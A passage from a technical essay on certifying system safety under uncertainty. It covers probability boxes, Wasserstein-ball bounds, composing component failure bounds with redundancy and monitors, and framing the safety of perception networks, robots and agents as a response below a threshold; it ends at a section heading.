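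Limited precision also helps. If the instrument in the example rounds to the nearest 0.01, the gap removes only a tenth of the probability of the reading, and belief in safety barely changes. A formula from the brittleness work gives a precision at which some allowed prior can push the estimated mean to 0.9. With one data point and a prior that fixes only the distribution of the mean, that precision is about one part in a million. With five moments fixed, it is about 10⁻²³, which no instrument has. The formula is only a sufficient condition, so the same shift could occur at coarser precision.

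I think the replies refute the claim that ordinary Bayesian estimates are worthless, but they do not show that an estimate can serve as a certificate, because a prior that agrees with everything the engineer knows may still give a misleadingly low failure probability.

### Probability boxes

An engineer can bound the possible distributions instead of weighting them. A *probability box* consists of an upper and a lower cumulative curve, and contains every distribution whose cumulative curve lies between them. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) reviews ways to build such boxes from data or theory, and to combine boxes from sources that disagree.

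Suppose the yearly maximum load on the beam follows a normal distribution with a mean between 19.5 and 20.5 and a standard deviation between 1.8 and 2.2. The box around these curves gives a failure probability between 1 in 470,000 and 1 in 2,100 a year. The box separates two kinds of uncertainty: the width of this interval comes from not knowing the exact mean and standard deviation, while the slope of the curves describes random variation in the load.

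Analysts can also calculate with boxes. If the beam's strength is below 220 megapascals with probability at most 1 percent, and the stress is above 220 with probability at most 1 percent, the beam fails with probability at most 2 percent. This holds however strength and stress depend on each other. The results are often wider than the optimal bound, because a box also includes distributions that are inconsistent with the known facts.

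A box accounts only for the uncertainties used to build it. The earlier Gumbel curve, with its failure probability of 1 in 260, lies outside the box above. Including Gumbel curves with the same ranges of mean and standard deviation raises the upper limit on the failure probability to 1 in 124.

### A ball around the data

*Distributionally robust optimisation* considers every distribution within a chosen distance of the data. This is usually the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The ball of radius r around N records contains every distribution that the engineer can reach by moving the records an average distance of at most r.

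*Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) describes a simple greedy procedure for finding the worst case in the ball. It moves the record closest to failure into the failure region, then the next closest, until the total distance moved reaches rN. If moving the last record all the way would exceed rN, only a fraction of its probability weight moves.

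Suppose the three heaviest yearly loads in ten years of records were 24.8, 22.3 and 21.2 kilonewtons per metre. The beam fails at 27.8, so these records are 3.0, 5.5 and 6.6 from failure. With r = 0.5, the budget is 5. Moving the heaviest record to the failure load uses 3, and the remaining 2 can move 2/5.5 = 0.36 of the next record there. The worst-case failure probability is therefore 1.36/10, or 13.6 percent.

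The dual form gives the same answer from the safe side:

highest failure probability = min over λ ≥ 0 of [λr + (1/N) Σ max(0, 1 − λdᵢ)].

Here dᵢ is the distance of record i from the failure region, and λ is the penalty per unit of movement. Any λ gives a valid upper bound. In the example, λ = 1/5.5 gives 0.091 + 0.045 = 0.136, which matches the greedy answer, so no other λ gives a lower bound.

Chen and colleagues point out two advantages over older methods. The ball can shrink towards the true distribution as data accumulate, whereas a set defined by a mean and a variance stays large even when the engineer knows both exactly. The ball also includes distributions with unrecorded loads. A ball based on relative entropy contains only distributions over the ten recorded loads, so it would imply that the beam cannot fail.

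### Choosing the radius

The bound holds only if the ball contains the true distribution, so the certificate depends mostly on the radius. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) chooses the radius so that the ball contains the true distribution at a stated confidence level, and the failure bound then holds at that same level. Finding that radius requires further knowledge about the distribution.

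Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a formula for a stricter distance, the largest movement of any part of the probability instead of the average. If the quantity has a limited range and its probability density is at least m throughout, then with K records and confidence 1 − β, a sufficient radius is

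r = (1/m) √(ln(2/β) / 2K).

For a density of at least 0.001 per kilonewton per metre, 50 years of records and 95 percent confidence, r is 192 kilonewtons per metre, many times larger than any plausible load. A million years of records would reduce r to 1.4 kilonewtons per metre. Long and colleagues note that engineers rarely know m, so in practice engineers tune the radius and lose the guarantee.

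Conformal prediction is the recommended default when the data and the future cases come from the same distribution, because it doesn't need the constant r. It uses a higher-ranked record as the limit, while the ball method adds r to the record's value. Conformal prediction needs the same minimum number of records as Wilks's bound. The ball method gives a finite limit with any number of records, but when there are few, that limit is only as credible as r.

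### The cost in conservatism

A ball is especially hard to use when failures must be rare. With the ten load records, a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 would require r to be at most 0.0003, because the heaviest record is 3.0 from failure. But with a standard deviation of 2, the average of ten records typically differs from the true average by about 0.5. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at least the difference between their averages, so a ball that small would almost certainly not contain the true distribution.

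Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, study balls around a normal distribution instead of around data, and measure distance by the average squared movement. The worst-case failure probability equals the normal probability of a larger failure region, which includes every input within some distance of the original region. They prove that as the threshold moves away, the worst-case probability falls no faster than the inverse square of the threshold's distance, whereas the normal tail falls exponentially.

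For a single input and a threshold six standard deviations above the mean, the normal failure probability is 10⁻⁹. A radius of one hundredth of a standard deviation raises it to 3 × 10⁻⁵, because the worst case counts every input more than 4.0 standard deviations above the mean as a failure. With the same radius, the threshold would have to be at least 316 standard deviations from the mean to certify a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, because even a small radius allows a tiny share of the probability to move very far.

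Averages are less sensitive to wrong assumptions than failure probabilities are. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the worst-case average over a ball of radius r exceeds the average over the data by at most r times the steepest slope of the quantity. Each extra kilonewton per metre adds 9 megapascals of stress to the beam, so r = 0.5 raises the average stress by at most 4.5 megapascals, or 2.5 percent. This limit does not apply to the failure probability, because even a small change in load can push a safe year over the threshold.

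### Recent work on changed conditions

The radius can also cover a difference between the test conditions and later use. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) studies parked electric cars that together serve as a battery. Their drivers may leave at different times than in the past. The paper acknowledges that guarantees are extremely hard to give without some link between the old and new distributions. Most recent methods assume such a link.

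*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes that the distribution of inputs shifts by a limited distance, but that any given input still produces the same output. For the beam, this covers heavier furniture but not rust. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) concerns a program that checks a controller's actions for safety by sampling from one assumed distribution and tightening the threshold to cover every distribution in the ball. This requires a limit on how fast the response can change. If each load on the beam might be up to 0.5 higher than in the samples, the equivalent would be to lower the failure threshold from 250 to 245.5 megapascals.

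*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) estimates the region that a moving system will stay in. It allows each sampled path to deviate by some distance, and the guarantee weakens by a term that depends on the ratio of the Wasserstein ball's radius to that distance. This is because the radius limits the average shift, and a small average shift means that few paths can shift far. If paths shift by 0.01 on average, for example, at most 2 percent of them can shift by 0.5 or more.

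*Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) offers a better justification for part of the radius. An adaptive controller continuously corrects the vehicle's motion, and a theorem limits how far the distribution of its true position can drift from the planned one. The engineer can therefore enforce that part of the radius through the controller's design instead of guessing it. Uncertainty about the surroundings must still be estimated from samples, and the guarantee lapses whenever the planner cannot find a plan that meets its constraints.

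### Too pessimistic or falsely precise?

Some critics say that worst-case bounds require margins nobody can build, while others say that assumed distributions give probabilities, such as 10⁻⁹, that no evidence supports. The table shows how many standard deviations above the mean the threshold must lie under each of three assumptions.

| Tolerance | Normal distribution | Any distribution with a single peak | Any distribution |
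|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 10⁻³ | 3.1 | 21 | 32 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.8 | 670 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.0 | 21,000 | 32,000 |

If the allowed probability of failure is 5 percent, an engineer who doesn't assume a normal distribution needs less than three times the margin of one who does. Many designs have room for that, but none has room for the margin needed at 10⁻⁹. Assuming that the distribution has a single peak hardly changes this.

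Owhadi and colleagues make a similar comparison for deviations of at least six standard deviations in either direction, which are 14 million times as probable in the worst case as under a normal curve. They call the comparison "almost perversely extreme", since even a moderate sample from that worst case would look nothing like a normal curve. A heavy-tailed bell curve, such as the Student t, is much harder to rule out. With more data, a Bayesian who considers only normal curves will settle on the one with the right mean and standard deviation, but its tail can still be wrong by orders of magnitude.

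It is therefore fair to complain that pessimism adds cost, but that doesn't make the normal curve any more likely to be true. Calculating both figures shows how much a certificate depends on the choice of curve. When they differ by a factor of a million, the engineer needs a reason to trust the curve's tail, such as a physical limit on the load or a mechanism known to produce that distribution.

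## How can bounds on components be combined into a bound on the whole system?

The bounds so far treat a system as a single response function. But engineers assemble most systems from parts, and certifying each part once and reusing the certificate would save work. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, ultimately want to build AI systems this way, from a stock of pre-certified components with adjustable parameters, each with a safety argument. Operators for combining components would add monitors, redundant channels and watchdogs (timers that intervene when a component stops responding). Assembling a system from this stock would also produce its safety case.

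Combining bounds on components into a bound on the whole system is a research goal. Rueß and Burton expect uncertainty quantification to provide "a mathematical underpinning of a design calculus for safe AI", but their paper contains no such calculus. They call their outline sketchy and speculative at times, and admit that AI has no comprehensive equivalent of the design operators developed for digital circuits. For example, a car might use two neural networks, one for a camera and one for a laser scanner, that each meet their specification. Rueß and Burton leave open when using both makes perception more certain.

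A working calculus would need at least the following:

- for each component, a bound on its failure probability and a precise description of the inputs and conditions for which the bound holds
- for each way of connecting components, a proven rule that gives a bound for the combination
- a check that the output of one component meets the conditions on which the next one's bound depends
- a rule for combining confidence levels, because many component bounds come from sample data
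- a rule for replacing a component without certifying the whole system again.

Rules for several of these tasks already exist, mostly outside AI.

### Adding failure probabilities

If a system can fail only when at least one of its components fails, its failure probability is at most the sum of theirs:

P[system fails] ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_n.

The probability that at least one component fails is at most the sum of the components' failure probabilities. This *union bound* holds however the failures depend on each other. If three stages each fail with probability at most 10⁻⁴, the system bound is 3 × 10⁻⁴. A machine that takes 10,000 actions, each with a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁶, fails at least once with probability at most 1 percent. When the sum is small, the bound is loose only if failures tend to coincide. If the 10,000 actions failed independently, each with probability 10⁻⁶, the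 probability of at least one failure would be 0.995 percent, close to the bound. If the three stages always failed together, the system's failure probability would be at most 10⁻⁴, a third of the bound.

Confidence levels combine in the same way. If each of three component bounds holds at 95 percent confidence, we can be at least 85 percent confident that all three are true. To reach 95 percent overall, each bound needs about 98.3 percent confidence. For a bound of 10⁻⁴, this raises the number of failure-free tests per component from 30,000 to 41,000.

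Testing the complete system 10,000 times without a failure would establish the same bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ as those 123,000 component tests. Certifying the parts by testing takes more tests because each part has to meet a stricter limit than the whole. Certifying the parts separately saves effort only if component tests are much easier to run, if several products share a component, or if a component's bound comes from a proof.

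### Redundant components

A backup can lower a system's failure probability because the system then fails only if both the component and the backup fail. Suppose a component fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, and a monitor that should catch such failures misses 1 dangerous situation in 100. If the two fail independently, the system fails with probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. If nothing is known about their dependence, the monitor may miss every failure of the component, so the bound is the smaller of the two probabilities, 10⁻³, the same as without the monitor.

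Measuring the monitor's miss rate on the component's own failures would avoid this problem. If the monitor misses 1 percent of those failures, the system's failure probability is 10⁻⁵ by the definition of conditional probability, without assuming independence. But showing that miss rate at 95 percent confidence takes about 300 component failures without a miss, and collecting them takes about 300,000 demands, as many as testing the complete system directly to 10⁻⁵ would take.

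Channels built by separate teams still don't fail independently, because some demands are harder than others for every team. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the joint failure probability of two channels as the product of their separate probabilities plus a covariance. The covariance, which engineers rarely know, measures how far the same demands are difficult for both channels. Suppose 1 percent of demands are hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of these and on no others. Each then has a failure probability of 10⁻³. Even if they fail independently on any given hard demand, they fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the product of their separate probabilities.

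Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is valid, based on the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of software, and the claim in the plant's safety case was only that it fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and simple enough that it may have no design faults. Let p_A be the probability that the main system fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the backup has a fault. They assume, pessimistically, that a faulty backup fails whenever the main system does. The plant is then unprotected only if the main system fails and the backup is faulty. Whether the backup has a fault does not depend on which demand arrives, so for known values of p_A and p_B the probability of this is at most p_A × p_B.

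With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², this again gives 10⁻⁵, but with a different meaning. The plant never fails in this way if the backup is faultless, but may fail on 1 in 1,000 demands if it is faulty. The factor of 10⁻² is the assessor's degree of doubt about the design, and it can't be measured as a frequency by observing demands at one plant, however many there are.

The assessor's doubts about the main system and its backup can also be linked. If the main system fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that its developers misunderstood the requirements, and so doubt the backup too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for faults common to both channels, so the bound becomes roughly C + p_A × p_B. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for common-cause faults. This doubles the bound in the example to 2 × 10⁻⁵, and improving either channel cannot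 bring it below 10⁻⁵.

Later work relaxes these conditions. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues replace the perfect backup with a "quasi-perfect" one, whose failures are too rare to matter in practice. In *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, Littlewood and Povyakalo start from the assessor's probability that two channels fail together no more often than independent ones would. If that probability is 90 percent for the component and monitor above, the bound is 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × 10⁻³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the 10 percent of doubt.

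### Passing uncertainty through a chain

Failure probabilities are too crude for describing components that pass numbers to each other, because several errors too small to count as component failures can add up to a system failure. In 2011 Topcu, Lucas, Owhadi and Ortiz published a method that bounds the oscillations of a whole system from separate studies of its modules, without requiring tests of the full system.

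The method describes each module by its *modulus of continuity* ω(δ), the most that an output can change when one input changes by at most δ and the others stay fixed. Suppose one system input can move the two outputs of the first module by at most 2 and 3. If the next module's response changes by at most 4 when its first input moves by 2, and by at most 1 when its second input moves by 3, the oscillation of the whole chain for that system input is at most 5. In general, for a module f followed by a module g,

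ω(g∘f, δ) ≤ Σ_k ω_k(g, ω(f_k, δ)),

where k runs over the quantities that f passes to g. The engineer repeats this step up to the final response, studying each module over a box that contains every value it might receive. The results are never smaller than the true oscillations, so McDiarmid's inequality remains valid when the engineer uses them instead.

*Hierarchical multiscale quantification of material uncertainty* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to another impact of a steel ball on a magnesium plate. The first module uses four strengths of a single magnesium crystal to compute four constants in a standard formula for how the metal deforms. The second module uses those constants to simulate the impact and compute the largest bulge in the back of the plate. Published values for one crystal strength range from 0.44 to 4.16 megapascals, but this strength contributes less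 to the uncertainty in the bulge than two others with narrower relative ranges. Most of the uncertainty from the three strengths that govern slip passes through a single constant, which describes how the metal's strength depends on the speed of deformation. A materials designer can therefore see which mechanism to work on without simulating crystals and impact together.

Liu and colleagues consider the bounds tight enough for engineering use but do not compute a failure probability from them. They found the changes and the boxes with a genetic algorithm, which may not reach the true extremes. The analysis also leaves out the misfit between the crystal model and the formula that replaces it. That misfit arises where the modules connect, so a team that studies one module at a time can easily overlook it.

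The method does not supply the margin, which depends on the mean response of the whole system. One run of the complete chain gives the mean to within the sum of the oscillations. If the threshold is further than that from the run's output, no input can cause a failure, and the engineer does not need a probability bound. In practice, the engineer has to run the linked models many times to estimate the mean, or bound it another way.

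The bound can also be very loose, because it adds effects that cancel in reality. Suppose a car calculates how fast it is approaching an obstacle from two distance readings taken 0.1 seconds apart. A constant sensor offset of half a metre has no effect on the difference between the readings, but the modular rule counts it once for each reading and allows for an error of 10 metres per second. The rule also fails to account for redundancy. A product of inputs is a natural model of a system that fails only when every backup fails. Wallstrom gives the example of a product of n inputs that each lie between 0 and 1. The product stays in the same range, but each input has an oscillation of 1, so the oscillations add up to n.

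Small amplifications compound in a long chain. If each stage can enlarge a change in its input by 10 percent, 50 stages can enlarge it by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. If each stage instead shrinks changes by 10 percent, about half a percent of the original change remains after 50 stages. If each stage also adds its own error, which can vary by 1, the final response can vary by as much as 1,164 in the amplifying chain but by less than 10 in the shrinking one. If these errors are independent, the diameters are 256 for the amplifying chain and 2.3 for the shrinking one. The amplification factors are worst cases, so a chain whose stages amplify only under rare conditions gets the same bound as one whose stages always amplify.

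### An emergency brake

Rueß and Burton's running example is a car that brakes by itself when a collision is imminent. Some illustrative numbers show how bounds on its components combine into a bound on the whole system. The car travels at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour). An emergency is an encounter in which it will hit an obstacle unless it brakes, and the tolerance is 5 collisions per 10,000 emergencies.

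Rueß and Burton propose working backwards from the controller to derive the requirement on perception. In this example, the controller brakes when perception reports an obstacle 27 metres ahead. If perception can overestimate the distance by 2 metres, the true distance may be only 25. At 15 metres per second, the car covers 4.5 metres in the 0.3 seconds before the brakes take hold, which leaves 20.5 metres to stop in. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of 15²/(2 × 20.5), or about 5.5 metres per second squared. Perception therefore has to report every obstacle in time and must not overestimate its distance by more than 2 metres. The requirement has to compare perception's output with the real road, because a report of "no obstacle" is safe only when the road is clear.

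A monitor with its own radar applies the brakes fully once stopping before the obstacle would require a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared. At this speed and with a delay of 0.2 seconds, that happens 18 metres from the obstacle. The component bounds are as follows.

| Component | What counts as a failure | Highest probability per emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | It reports the obstacle too late or overestimates the distance by more than 2 metres | 10⁻³ |
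| Controller and brakes | They do not stop the car after a correct report | 10⁻⁴ |
| Monitor | It does not stop the car when perception has failed | 10⁻² |

The third bound is the usual kind of test result, measured over all emergencies with perception switched off. A collision requires either a failure of the controller and brakes, or a failure of both perception and monitor. The union bound gives

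P[collision] ≤ 10⁻⁴ + P[perception and monitor both fail].

| Known about perception and monitor | Bound on the collision probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing about their dependence | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| The monitor fails in at most a tenth of the cases where perception fails | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| They fail independently | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The first figure is the same as without a monitor, and it is above the tolerance. The other two would certify the car.

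Perception and monitor failures are not independent here, because rain makes both more likely, and an engineer cannot see this from the component bounds. Suppose it rains heavily in 1 percent of emergencies, and the wet road then limits deceleration to 6 metres per second squared. That is enough to avoid a collision when the controller brakes, but not when the monitor does, because it brakes later. The monitor fails in every rainy emergency and in no others, so its bound of 10⁻² holds. Perception fails in 8 percent of rainy emergencies and 0.02 percent of the rest, so its bound of 10⁻³ holds too. But they fail together with probability 8 × 10⁻⁴, and the collision probability can be as high as 9 × 10⁻⁴. An engineer who multiplied the two bounds would have certified a car that exceeds the tolerance.

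The engineer could set the monitor to brake at 24 metres, where a deceleration of 5.4 metres per second squared is enough. But in an ordinary stop the brakes do not take effect until about 22.5 metres from the obstacle, so the monitor would override the controller nearly every time.

### Calculi for programs and contracts

Computer scientists already have a calculus that derives such bounds mechanically, provided that the system is a program with known probabilities. It extends Edsger Dijkstra's *weakest precondition*, the set of all starting states from which a program is certain to end in a desired state. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan developed the version for programs that make random choices. Its *weakest pre-expectation* wp(C, f) is the average value of f after program C has run, as a function of the starting state. If f is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, this average is the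 collision probability. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (2026) sets out the main rules:

- For C₁ followed by C₂, work backwards: wp(C₁; C₂, f) = wp(C₁, wp(C₂, f)).
- For a random choice that runs C₁ with probability p and C₂ otherwise, take the weighted average p × wp(C₁, f) + (1 − p) × wp(C₂, f).
- For a choice with no known probabilities, take the smaller of the two values in each state.

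The third rule is suitable when the outcome is desirable. For a harmful one such as a collision, the engineer needs the larger value, as in *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026). *Quantifier Elimination and Craig Interpolation, Quantitatively* (2025) covers both versions and calls the larger value "angelic" and the smaller "demonic". These names are misleading when f measures harm, because the angelic value is then the worst case.

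For the brake, the calculation works backward from the end. After a correct report, the collision probability is 10⁻⁴. After a perception failure, it is 10⁻² if the program treats the monitor as a separate random choice. Going back one step gives 0.999 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.001 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, the independent result. If the monitor's success after a perception failure is instead a choice with no known probability, the calculus uses the larger possible collision probability, which is 1, and the same step gives 1.1 × 10⁻³. The calculus reproduces both bounds, and the engineer has to state the assumption about dependence in the program text.

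According to *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (2025), the pre-expectation gives zero weight to runs that never end, whatever f is, so a controller that hangs would count as one that never crashes. *Foundations for Deductive Verification of Continuous Probabilistic Programs* (2025) describes a "liberal" version that adds the probability of not finishing, which is the safe choice for an upper bound on failure. It also handles continuous distributions by replacing each integral with sums that are certain to lie above or below it, so the results are true bounds.

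The main obstacle for AI is that the rules require the probability of every random choice. *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* extends the rules to programs that have only partial information about their surroundings and keep a probability distribution over the possible states. Such a program resembles a controller with imperfect sensors, but the programmer still has to specify how often each sensor is wrong. A neural network doesn't come with a known error rate, so the programmer can include it only as a choice with unknown probabilities or with a bound obtained from another source.

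*Assume-guarantee contracts* can use bounds obtained by other methods. A contract states what a module may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses a probabilistic form, in which the system must keep the probability that its cost exceeds a limit c below α. From this requirement and a contract for the other modules, the paper derives the *quotient*, which is what the remaining module must guarantee. For the brake, the tolerance α is 5 × 10⁻⁴, and the controller and brakes account for 10⁻⁴ of it. Without a monitor, perception may therefore fail in at most 4 emergencies in 10,000.

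Deglurkar and colleagues focus mainly on perception and prediction modules that report their own uncertainty. They argue that a reported uncertainty is meaningful only through how later modules use it. A warning of low confidence is useless if the planner doesn't act on it, and a crude score may be good enough if the planner slows down at the right moments. They tested the approach on driving data from Boston and Singapore and on a system that warns pilots of obstacles on a runway. But they described the later modules' behaviour using histograms built from data, so the resulting requirements are estimates rather than guaranteed bounds.

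Contracts also make it easier to replace a component. If a new controller handles every perception output that the old one did, the certificate for perception remains valid. Rueß and Burton state this condition with the two controllers reversed, which would allow a replacement that handles fewer outputs.

### Feedback and interactions

The modular method of Topcu and colleagues does not allow closed loops, and Deglurkar and colleagues assume that each pass through the modules ends in a single decision. A real car runs in a loop, because its actions change what its sensors detect next, which affects its next action. Rueß and Burton suggest unrolling the loop when there are few rounds, so that each round becomes a new stage in a chain. A controller that acts ten times a second for five seconds becomes a chain of 50 stages, and if each stage amplifies errors by 10 percent, the whole chain amplifies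 them by a factor of 117. Unrolling gives a useful bound if the controller shrinks errors in each round, as a well-designed one does, but the engineer has to prove this for every state the car can reach, including those in which perception is slightly wrong.

The loop also changes how often a component receives each kind of input. If no kind of input becomes more than k times as frequent as it was in the tests, the failure probability grows by at most a factor of k, but k can be very large. For example, hard braking tips a car forward and tilts its camera towards the road. If a thousandth of the test images had that tilt and every image during an emergency stop has it, k is 1,000, and a perception bound of 10⁻³ rises to 1. The engineer therefore has to test perception separately under braking. Similarly, a bound of 10⁻⁶ per action covers a run of 10,000 actions only if it holds in the states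 that the earlier actions produce.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) observe in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that complex systems often fail through unforeseen interactions between parts that all work as specified. They count the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447 among such cases. The union bound gives these failures a probability of zero because it rests on the assumption that the system fails only if a component does. A complete bound must add the probability that the system fails even though every component meets its guarantee. Engineers use hazard analysis to look for such failures, but no composition rule quantifies their probability.

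Bloomfield and Rushby's account of a fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 shows how little we may learn about a system from a detection rate. A self-driving Uber car hit a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the laser scanner 0.4 seconds later. But the system kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other object, so its tracking software never established where she was heading. Perception worked if judged only by whether the sensors detected an object, but the software that predicted her path also needed a stable classification. A check between contracts should reveal this kind of mismatch.

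### Simple monitors and diversity

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that high assurance should come from a conventional guard around the learned components, not from the components themselves. The guard would be simple enough for engineers to analyse completely. This approach suits an unmanned aircraft that must stay within a certain airspace, because an ordinary navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back, whatever the learned controller does. Rueß and Burton describe a similar arrangement, called *Simplex*, in which a certified decision module switches from a high-performance controller to a safe one when it detects that the safety rules may be broken.

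Littlewood and Rushby's product rule gives a quantitative reason to keep the guard simple. An engineer may multiply by 10⁻² if that is the probability that the guard contains a fault, but not if it is the share of emergencies that the guard misses. A learned guard will almost certainly miss some cases, so only the second kind of figure is available for it. For monitored systems in continuous operation, Littlewood and Rushby bound the failure rate by

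M + F × P,

where F is the failure rate of the main system, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the failure rate of shared parts such as sensors. If F is 10⁻⁵ per hour, P is 10⁻³ and M is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

For the emergency brake, the rule covers the monitor's logic but not its radar. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a monitor responds to a measured property, which may represent the real event well in some situations and badly in others. This is a matter of reliability, and reliabilities cannot simply be multiplied. The failure on the rainy road is of this kind, because the monitor braked as its designers intended.

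False alarms can be dangerous too. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and as a sign that a data connection had failed. The Airbus really was rolling that fast, because it had stalled. The monitor reset the connection, and the pilots' instrument screens went blank while they were trying to recover. Adding a monitor reduces one failure probability but introduces another, so the system certificate has to include both.

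On the road, a guard must detect other vehicles and pedestrians, which is difficult without machine learning. If it checks the car's planned actions against the main system's perception of the road, it gives no protection when that system misses a pedestrian. A second perception system with different sensors and training data should help, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones. But they call it simplistic to multiply two failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴ to get 10⁻⁸. Like Butler and Finelli, they see no feasible way to validate independence at that level, although they think modest confidence in it is attainable.

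They therefore recommend several layers of protection, like those in nuclear plants. The main system drives, a learned system with a different design checks for unsafe plans, and a conventional emergency brake acts last. The certificate depends only on the emergency brake. The middle layer makes the brake's abrupt stops rare enough for passengers and other drivers to tolerate.

This arrangement certifies the car only against accidents that the last layer can detect and prevent. For every other type of accident, the car's bound is no better than that of its learned components. One American study sorted accidents with human drivers into 37 categories. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

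## Can the safety of an AI system be stated as a response staying below a threshold?

An AI system has no response as obvious as the stress in a steel beam, which a strain gauge can measure. Its safety can still always be stated formally, because X can be everything random that happens while the system is in use, and the response G can be 1 if somebody comes to harm and 0 otherwise. But then someone has to define harm, detect it and justify a distribution for X. The table gives a more specific formulation for each of three systems.

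| | Perception network in a car | Household robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs X | The scene ahead in an emergency, with its light, weather and sensor noise | The home, the person's habits and the task | The user's request, the files and websites the agent meets, and the randomness in its choice of words |
| Distribution P | Emergencies on the roads where the car may drive | Homes that buy the robot | Whatever users ask and the internet returns |
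| Response G | Overestimate of the distance to the obstacle | Largest force on a person during a task | Harm score for the whole task, from 0 to 10 |
| Threshold a | 2 metres | Force at which injury begins | 7, for example |
| Who measures G | People who label images, or a more accurate sensor | A simulator, or a dummy with force sensors | A person or a second model that reads the record of the task |

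### A perception network in a car

The perception network has the clearest response of the three, provided that a missed obstacle counts as an infinite overestimate. Measuring it requires the true distance, which usually depends on people who draw boxes around the objects in recorded images. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that these boxes can be missing, misplaced or wrongly labelled. A labeller's mistake can hide a mistake by the network, so

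P[true failure] ≤ P[measured failure] + P[the label hides a failure].

Suppose labellers overlook one pedestrian in 1,000, and the network overlooks the same ones because they are hard to see. The test would show no misses, but it could not support a bound below 10⁻³ on the network's miss rate.

A proof would avoid sampling error, but the National Academies point out that it is unclear how to specify formally that an image contains a car. Existing proofs cover narrower properties, such as whether an output stays the same when the pixels change very slightly, and the methods do not scale to large networks. The remaining option is testing, and its reliability depends on how closely the test images match real roads. One network that appeared to distinguish bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. A car could be designed not to drive in untested conditions, but it would have to recognise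 those conditions with the same imperfect sensors.

The response can be easier to define for the whole car than for its object detector. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that engineers can formalise the safety of a vehicle even when they cannot formalise correct object detection. A collision can be defined without reference to what the network detected. The inputs remain a problem because other drivers adapt. If people drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, a failure rate from earlier test drives no longer applies.

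### A household robot

A robot policy is the rule that converts what a robot senses into movements. For a robot that helps an elderly person at home, force is easy to measure but leaves out most of the ways to cause injury, including hot soup, the wrong pills and a rug left folded at the top of the stairs. Engineers can add a response for each hazard, divide it by its own limit and take the largest:

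G(X) = max(force / force limit, temperature / temperature limit, …), with a = 1.

This covers only the hazards on the list, and some of them, such as the wrong pills, have no natural unit.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a general definition of harm instead. Each outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1, and the engineer sets a default utility for what one would normally expect. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and another action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose the default is 0.8. The robot serves soup at once and the person burns a hand, an outcome with a utility of 0.5. Waiting a minute would have given 0.9. Serving the soup at once therefore caused harm, and the response could be the shortfall from the default, which is 0.3.

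In difficult cases, the choice of default determines whether a system has caused harm. If the person falls and the robot keeps vacuuming, the robot causes no harm compared with a home that has no robot, but it does cause harm compared with a carer who would have called for help. Dalrymple and colleagues regard their definition as a starting point and expect it to be very difficult to apply to a realistic model of the world.

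The table lists the person's habits rather than their movements as inputs because people move differently when a robot is nearby. If X contained the movements, its distribution would change with every new version of the policy. With habits as the input, G has to include how people react to the robot, so a simulator must model human behaviour as well as mechanics.

### A language-model agent

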